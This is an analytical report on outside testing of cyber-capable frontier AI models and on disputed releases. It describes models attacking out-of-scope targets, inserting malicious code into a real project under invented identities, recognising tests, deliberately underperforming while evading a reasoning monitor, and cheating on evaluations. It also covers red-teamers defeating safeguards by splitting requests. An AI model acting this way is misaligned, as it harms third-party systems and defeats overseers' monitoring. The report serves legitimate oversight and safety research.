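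The testers left K3's safeguards on and found that the safeguards "did not prevent" attempts at cyber exploitation. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment appeared. Anyone with enough hardware could then run K3 without the company's filters and train away any remaining refusals, so the finding about the model's underlying ability mattered more than the one about its safeguards. In a separate comparison that month, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

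### How little ten runs settle

A model that finishes three of ten attempts has an estimated success rate of 30%, but with so few runs the result depends heavily on luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the result. The lower end, about 7%, is the rate at which a model would finish three or more of ten attempts only 2.5% of the time. The upper end, about 65%, is the rate at which it would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The table gives intervals calculated the same way for the other results, treating the runs as independent.

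| Model on The Last Ones | Attempts finished | True success rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

All four ranges overlap. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and finished nine of their 20 combined attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would still occur about 37% of the time. So the rise from three to six is weak evidence that the model had improved. UK AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%.

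The average number of steps is more informative, because each run contributes a score from 0 to 32 instead of a yes or no. It is also harder to interpret, because a model that always stops at step 22 has the same average as one that finishes half its runs and stops at step 12 in the rest.

Ten runs are enough to show that a model can complete an attack, which is often what a capability threshold requires, but far too few to estimate how often it will succeed, which matters to someone defending a network. With ten tries, an attacker would succeed at least once about half the time if the true success rate were 7%, and almost always if it were 65%.

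### Hardened targets and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra depends on the model's success against well-defended targets. The company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised its work without offering ideas. OpenAI reported in the model's card that Astra built a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official version. Starting from an ordinary account, it also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

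Irregular, the commercial testing firm, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*: offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular's main test suite, FrontierCyber, requires models to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. It solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

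OpenAI published Irregular's results in the card on 3 September, the day it began releasing Astra, so readers could see the difference at once. The results may differ because OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents at its highest reasoning setting, while Irregular worked in closed environments with no public internet access. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened".

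OpenAI withheld the names of its targets to protect systems that may still be vulnerable, so outsiders cannot settle the question by repeating the test. Its accounts also differ slightly. According to the card, Astra used one flaw to complete its attack on the operating system, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model combined several. The accounts may describe different runs, which an outsider with access to the logs could easily check.

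Tests on UK AISI's Zero Energy range supported OpenAI's rating more strongly. The institute and the American security company SpecterOps built the range to simulate the network of a fictional firm doing sensitive research, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The builders planted no route for an attacker to find. The models' one objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they were given no login credentials.

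The range took five months to build, and UK AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time, according to a news agency report published by the Swiss radio station RFJ. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt and in all 12 runs. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, but if Sol had a similar number of attempts, luck cannot plausibly explain the gap between the two generations.

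These results match OpenAI's ratings. Both Astra models, which it rated "Critical", came close to meeting its condition about new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, while Sol, which it rated "High", did not.

The match is imperfect because Zero Energy was easier than UK AISI had intended. The setup error in the models' starting access meant that the test measured what an intruder could do after gaining a foothold. The institute had also turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. UK AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside.

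UK AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards disabled and published the results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale had stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. GPT-6 Astra had been available since September, so the public had been able to use it for almost three months before learning of its success on the range. UK AISI's earlier ranges were all easier, so they could not have measured how models perform at this level of difficulty.

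Irregular found GPT-6.2 Astra no better than GPT-6 Astra, but UK AISI placed the new model at the frontier for cyber capability, according to thezvi. On Zero Energy, both models succeeded every time, but the new model cut the median run from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and its cost from $429 to $168. Success rates alone would not show this speedup, which would leave a defender 27 fewer hours to catch an intruder.

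### Staying within the assignment

In Astra's model card, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting limits on what it was allowed to do. Some of the evidence came from replaying 54,218 of OpenAI employees' coding tasks in simulation with each model. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

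UK AISI found the opposite order in a different setting. It gave the models difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software projects in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. UK AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the models could not reach any real system.

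Both results could be right. A model rarely has a reason to attack anything during an ordinary coding task, while it may look outside a hacking exercise that it cannot solve. But security customers will use a cyber-capable model for hacking exercises. UK AISI's test suggests that Astra was not the safer of the two models for this work, though a buyer who relied on OpenAI's coding simulation would have concluded that it was.

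UK AISI tested Astra before release, and OpenAI included some of the findings in the card, which gave the figure as 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The rate of 29.2% and the comparison with older models followed on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. Chance can't explain the difference, since 60 of 499 is consistent only with true rates of about 9% to 15%. The higher rate probably comes from a different set of simulations, as UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card appeared. Anyone who quotes either number should say which set of tests it comes from.

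Clearer instructions removed most of the misbehavior in these simulations. When UK AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, Astra misbehaved in two of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

UK AISI had also recorded out-of-scope actions outside a simulation. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, it counted 19 such actions in 10 runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

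OpenAI and UK AISI largely agreed on whether people can monitor Astra. Both found that the model had become much better at controlling its chain of thought. In UK AISI's tests, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol.

UK AISI also found that on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that outside users normally see were missing. OpenAI's own monitors read the full reasoning, so its staff could easily overlook a fault that affects only customers.

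### Whether outside findings have changed a release

The public record is limited and contains no well-documented case in which an outside test delayed the release of a cyber-capable model or led its developer to change the model's rating.

The clearest case of outsiders strengthening a safeguard is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. The team found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's other protections initially seemed to make the flaws useless, and CAISI needed experts in both ordinary security and AI agents to show that the flaws could be exploited.

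OpenAI presents this work as an example of outside testing that led to real security improvements. But CAISI tested the product's own security, not the model's hacking ability, and it attacked a version already on sale, so its findings came too late to affect the decision to release it.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute is already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. It names no cases, so readers cannot tell how serious those vulnerabilities were or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

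Outside findings have had a more visible effect on model cards. OpenAI included UK AISI's unfavourable results in Astra's card and counted Irregular's tests among the expert assessments behind the "Critical" rating. At launch, it also extended its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour to every customer task in which Astra uses tools. This was a sensible response to UK AISI's findings, but OpenAI described it as an extension of its internal monitoring and did not attribute it to the institute. The July attack on Hugging Face would have given the company a strong reason to extend the monitoring even without those findings.

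Developers may also fix problems that testers report without either side mentioning them in public, possibly for good security reasons. But the public can't tell from an on-schedule release whether the testers found nothing, the developer fixed everything they found, or the developer ignored their findings. To know, the public would need to see the findings, the developer's response and ideally the results of a second test.

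### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real work. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI systems, examined a near-final version of Astra. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's samples included a statement in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Because of these statements and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence of how the model behaves in general.

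Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half the tests, the tester will measure a rate of 2%, and if it recognises them all, zero. The stated rate of recognition is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without writing this down. In the model card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra.

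Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. Astra often considered whether UK AISI's environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If it attacked outside targets only when it had rightly concluded that they were fake, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of danger. However, UK AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. A model that attacks whenever it believes its surroundings are fake could therefore attack real targets by mistake.

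Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to underperform on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

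The experiment measured what Astra can do when instructed, so it does not establish that the model would underperform without being told to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back in some biology tests after detecting that it was being tested, and sees possible signs of the same in some of UK AISI's work. He bases this on uneven scores, which could have other causes. On Zero Energy, at least, the model performed far better than its testers had expected.

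### Missing defenders and larger budgets

Most cyber ranges lack the security staff who watch a real company's network. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy included software that blocks suspicious programs on individual machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion. GPT-6 Astra's median run took almost two days, which would have given a competent team many chances to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes, short enough to finish overnight.

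Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulated network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Some of these differences would make a real network harder to attack and others would make it easier, so a model's score on the simulated network does not translate directly into a level of risk.

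UK AISI also did not use Zero Energy to measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled person who steered a model past its mistakes might achieve more than the model could alone.

Test scores can also mislead because models sometimes cheat, gaining credit without doing the task as intended. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding such behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scores can depend heavily on how testers analyse the runs. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol produced three incompatible time horizons, which are estimates of how long a task the model can complete, measured in human working time. Quoting only one would give a false impression of precision.

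The computing budget may matter most. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* reports that the institute has since warned people to always interpret a new model's cyber risks in light of the budget used to estimate them. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could get one by ending each run early, and a tester with little money might get one unintentionally.

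UK AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

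GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. UK AISI had allowed up to 50 million tokens for the hardest capture-the-flag puzzles in its Mythos Preview evaluation. Under the same limit, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs on Zero Energy would have counted as failures, unless the model had found a solution that used fewer tokens.

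## Releases that went ahead without an outside tester

UK AISI can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest model for hacking, without giving it to the institute. Accounts of why it did so still conflict. Earlier disputes, from 2025 and early 2026, were mostly about late model cards and contested safeguards.

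### What Mythos 5.1 could do

On 1 September, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, with classifiers that block hacking tasks likely to help attackers more than defenders. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it directly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair calls this the company's most capable model for cyber tasks and reports four tests with the safeguards off. In one, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out the browser's process sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat. In another test, ExploitBench, the model gained full code execution in 222 of 410 runs against Chrome's JavaScript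 engine. It also searched fully patched open-source software for new flaws and took control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

Anthropic sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations alone, develop new offensive methods and adapt to stay inside a network. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but acknowledged that it was getting closer to Tier 2.

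The four tests are an incomplete basis for that judgement. They all measure how well the model finds flaws or writes exploits. None is a cyber range, which would test more directly whether the model can complete an operation alone. UK AISI has such ranges, and Anthropic included the institute's range tests in the card when it released Claude Opus 5 in July.

Anthropic's version of the fourth test, ExploitGym, has a further weakness. An exploit counts only if it uses the assigned flaw, and Anthropic had each model judge whether its own exploits did. The benchmark's designers had checked their automated judging method against experts' verdicts, but a separate judge would still have been more convincing.

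### The outsiders who did test it

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself but also gave METR access to the model for 10 business days. METR studied whether the model could automate AI research, which is a separate capability from hacking.

Three commercial testers tried to get past the safeguards on Fable 5.1:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on the task and sent more than 6,500 requests. It obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did end up with one, after splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps.
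- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker drew useful answers to two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. In a separate set of 24 coding scenarios it produced no working exploits.

These results are useful evidence of what an ordinary customer could extract, but they provide little evidence of the bare model's hacking ability. The card's cyber chapter relies on Anthropic's own runs to assess that ability, and it names no government tester.

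Of the five situations set out at the start, this case is the absence of a usual tester. It may also involve secret results. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations. If any of them tested the model's hacking ability, the cyber chapter doesn't include their findings.

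The card also describes an incident that supports outside testing. In one of thousands of trials, a partner caught Fable 5.1 exploiting a weakness in a test environment to read files it should not have had access to. The partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same earlier. Anthropic considered the incident mild, but wrote that external evaluators had caught it and more serious incidents in recent cyber tests, while its own evaluations had caught none of them.

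### From the export order to the reversal

The US government had already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models before the September dispute. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The administration feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). In August, senators complained in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the administration's actions raised serious concerns about process and transparency.

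The government later lifted the controls. IT Pro reported that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to end the dispute.

Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only. The company said in its launch post that it was working with the US government to expand access to other partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Jones described the launch as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

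British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office was milder in public, saying that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. He defended the institute's position, writing that its relationships "enable us to test a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

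That defence is partly convincing, since the institute had tested Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical". But it also implies that UK AISI sees only some models, and in this case the institute did not control which ones.

Parliament also had difficulty getting answers from the institute. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting was not confirmed until that week, and that the date offered fell when members were away. The committee wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI, business and work, not because of Mythos 5.1.

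On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

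A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. Neither company confirmed that it had withheld Opus 5.5, Sol or Luna, so the evidence for the request is much stronger than the evidence that it affected those three models.

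On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions, according to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. OpenAI has since said that UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November.

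### Whether Anthropic chose to leave UK AISI out

The early reports presented the omission as Anthropic's decision. The Financial Times wrote that the company had declined to submit the model, and the outlets that followed its story used similar language. Anthropic did not explain the omission.

After Politico's story, Mint reported that Anthropic appeared to have followed the White House request so far, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. Butcher wrote that an order to American companies "last month", meaning September, had prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so an order given later that month cannot explain why outside testing didn't happen before the release. The White House may have made its request earlier, as the official's talk of an existing policy suggests, but none of these reports gives the date Anthropic received it.

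GPT-6 Astra also complicates the official's account. UK AISI tested it before its release on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1. If the policy covered every new frontier model, the Americans must have finished reviewing Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it before release. Otherwise, either OpenAI ignored the request or the policy was less uniform than the official claimed.

The American-only launch also does not fully explain why UK AISI was kept from testing the model before release. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5, even though the government had also restricted that model to selected American organisations.

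Anthropic's own precautions may have played a part. Mythos 5 had taken most of the out-of-scope actions that UK AISI recorded in its July cyber tests. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, using invented identities to get it approved. Ticong reports that Anthropic responded in August by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening its containment and monitoring. This pause could have left UK AISI without the next model even if the US government had made no request, but it would not easily explain why American bodies reportedly received access.

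These explanations can overlap, since a company that turns down a tester at its government's request has still made a choice. The distinction still matters for accountability. If Anthropic acted alone, it weakened a practice it had previously supported. But if it followed a request, the US government overrode a British safety check without announcing it. The available accounts do not show which happened.

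### What a test by UK AISI would have added

The case for keeping the model in the United States at first is that it could find serious flaws in software that American agencies use, and reviewing it first would give those agencies time to fix them before more people had access. That justifies having UK AISI test the model later, but not leaving it out. If a developer launches as soon as the American review ends, a request for American agencies to go first in practice excludes UK AISI from testing before release.

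Anthropic could also argue that the omission put few people at risk. When the classifiers flag a cyber request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic found that this happened consistently across its cyber tests and concluded that Fable 5.1 offers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. At launch, the company had not yet opened Mythos 5.1 to its verification programme for security professionals.

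This argument depends on the classifiers catching harmful requests and on the company vetting its Mythos customers well. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level, so the classifiers are not meant to stop ordinary requests of that kind. Every Claude Enterprise customer can also use Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.1, but only to find flaws and suggest patches.

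The strongest reason to involve UK AISI was that it had seen Mythos 5 act outside its assignment in July, so it was well placed to check whether Mythos 5.1 behaved better. According to Ticong, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in the company's own simulation, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. An outside test under July's conditions, properly contained this time, would have been a better comparison.

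The lack of an outside tester also affected the safeguards. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving government researchers early versions of its safeguards and said their findings had led to changes. UK AISI can still test a product after launch, as any customer can, but customers normally get only the version with safeguards on. By then, attackers can already exploit any flaw the institute finds.

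Finally, testing by the US centre is a poor substitute for testing by UK AISI as far as the public is concerned. UK AISI regularly publishes results, while the US centre has stopped publishing its research. A developer that switched from UK AISI to the US centre could be as well informed as before, but the public could be left with no published results.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

In the best-known cases of 2025, the public had to judge each release without a model card, and it was unclear what outsiders had tested.

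Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, labelled as experimental, and published a model card on 16 April. In an open letter that August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that UK AISI and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody outside the company had tested the model, but it does not establish that the testers had finished by the 25 March release.

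OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The 2023 White House commitments allowed the same exemption, since they covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. A developer can truthfully say that a model is not its most powerful without publishing any evidence of how much it would help an attacker.

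xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, safety researchers at two competitors, criticised the company publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that it had evaluated the model for dangerous abilities. The short card that followed in August gave readers some results, but by then customers had been using Grok 4 for weeks.

All three companies have since taken on more outside testing, to different degrees. OpenAI has changed most visibly. The cyber part of its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections for Irregular, the American centre and UK AISI. Google DeepMind and xAI both signed testing agreements with the American centre in May 2026, though these do not oblige them to submit every model. The Telegraph also named Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models UK AISI could see again after the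 October reversal.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating its own Preparedness Framework and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

The complaint was about safeguards rather than the lack of an outside tester. OpenAI's framework calls for protections against misuse by customers and against misalignment, in which the model itself might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. The Midas Project argued that a "High" cyber rating alone required the protections against misalignment, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

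OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined "High" cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations, which measure related skills, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

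The dispute is partly about what OpenAI's framework required and partly about how long the model could work alone. An outside tester could have measured how long it could work alone, and that evidence would have been more persuasive than the judgement of OpenAI's own staff. But no test of the model could settle what the framework required. When a developer finds its own rule ambiguous at the moment it applies and adopts the reading that permits the release, an auditor or regulator needs the authority to interpret the rule.

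The complaint also shows why a published framework is useful. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had put its conditions in writing. That would have been much harder if OpenAI had promised only to act responsibly.

### Open weights and the last chance to test

The developer of a closed model can still restrict or withdraw it in response to a test done after release. Developers cannot recall published weights, so outsiders have to test an open model before release for their findings to affect the decision.

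The Kimi K3 assessment is a useful comparison because UK AISI and the American centre published it four days before Moonshot released the weights. Four days is very little time to act on a finding, but the assessment could still have informed the decision to release, which it could not have done a week later.

It is not established whether any outsider tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 for hacking ability before their developers published the weights in 2026. They therefore cannot count as proven cases of release without outside testing, but they should not be presumed to have been tested either. To settle this, each developer would need to name the tester, the version tested and the date the testing finished. An evaluation dated after the release, however thorough, would belong to the fourth of the five situations.

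An open model can be more dangerous than a closed one even if it is less capable. A closed model's owner can monitor accounts and ban attackers, but nobody can do so for a copy running on an attacker's own hardware. Developers of open models overlook this difference if they argue that their models usually trail the best closed ones, which outsiders may already have tested, and are therefore unlikely to cause a disaster if the stronger models haven't.

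For the same reason, outsiders should test an open model with its refusals removed, and ideally after extra training for hacking. Developers can allow time for this by first offering the model only through their own servers and withholding the weights until outsiders have finished testing. This delays the release of the weights somewhat, but developers can still decide not to release them at all.

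### How far these cases can be trusted

These cases don't show how often developers skip outside testing. To estimate that, a researcher would need a list of every cyber-capable release, including the uneventful ones, and would have to find out who tested each. These cases came to light because someone complained or spoke to a journalist. They probably overstate the problem at companies with well-known testing partners, because people notice when those partners are absent, and understate it at companies that never had testing partners.

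A tester's absence from a card is also weak evidence that no test took place. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare a draft of the Mythos 5.1 card's alignment chapter with internal discussions, and published the resulting review. The review mentioned two further observations that the chapter covered only in aggregate. Anthropic said these came from external partners and that it needed third-party approval to describe them. METR drew on a source that it could not disclose. A government might impose much stricter limits on what a company can publish about a classified test.

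A reader could just as easily make the opposite mistake and be reassured by METR's name in the card, without noticing that METR was studying AI research and not hacking. The table therefore separates what is known about outside testing from what is known about each model's cyber ability.

| Release | Which situation it fits | Cyber ability | Outside testing before release | Objection and response |
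|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Possibly tested too late; dates unclear | No card at first release | Google said UK AISI and others tested it, but not that they finished before release | British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments; Google denied it |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Unclear | No card | Not established | OpenAI said the model was not at the frontier |
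| Grok 4, July 2025 | Unclear | Public benchmarks, published weeks later | Not established | Researchers at competitors objected; xAI published a card in August |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | None; the dispute was about safeguards | Treated as "High" by OpenAI | Not the subject of the complaint | The Midas Project alleged a breach of the framework; OpenAI called the wording ambiguous |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and MiMo-V2.6, 2026 | Unclear | Not established by a pre-release outside test | Not established | Publishing the weights ruled out a recall |
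| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | A usual tester was absent; other results may be secret | Anthropic's strongest to date, in its lower risk tier | METR on AI research; three firms on Fable 5.1's safeguards; American bodies reportedly had access | British officials were concerned; Anthropic gave no reason |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | A usual tester may have been absent | Not covered in the reports of the request | White House asked for US testing before UK AISI's; withholding unconfirmed | Washington reportedly reversed the request by 11 October |

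## How much access, time and independence testers have

Outside testers named in a model card may have had a few days with the product as customers receive it, or weeks with an unrestricted model and the developer's own records. The contract between tester and developer also affects what the public learns. METR (2026) told readers of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

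### What each level of access can answer

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internals.

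The most limited form of black-box access is the ordinary API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model. Testers can use it to find out whether a customer could obtain a working exploit and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. They learn little about how capable the model is without those safeguards, and request limits can leave them too few attempts to calculate a reliable success rate.

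To measure that skill, for example on a cyber range, the tester needs the classifiers switched off or a "helpful-only" version that answers every request. OpenAI's cybersecurity testers have tested models both with and without safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Comparing the two shows how much protection the safeguards add.

Even an unrestricted model can score low because the tester used the wrong tools. OpenAI acknowledges that a standard harness, or scaffolding, can understate a model's ability, and cites GPT-5.5's results on the company's own cyber ranges as an example. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the harness of Codex, its coding product.

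A tester who can also read the full chain of thought can more easily tell whether a failed attack reflects a lack of skill, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI gave METR this access to Sol as well. Such access is less useful with a model like Astra, which is much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

Grey-box access also lets testers find out how dangerous a model would become if an attacker trained it for hacking, because they can train it that way themselves. This matters most for open models. It also helps them measure how often a model does something rare. If a model issues a particular destructive command once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can calculate the rate directly. This works much less well for a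 long attack that could succeed by thousands of different routes.

Internal documents let a tester check the developer's claims as well as the model. With test logs, for instance, a tester could find out how many runs lay behind GPT-6 Cyber's breach rate of 0.07%. Developers sometimes share much less. In one case that Charnock and colleagues describe, METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Testers who can review a developer's reasoning in detail may disagree with it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small survey with coarse questions. That report concerned the automation of AI research, but a reviewer could examine a claim about hacking in the same way.

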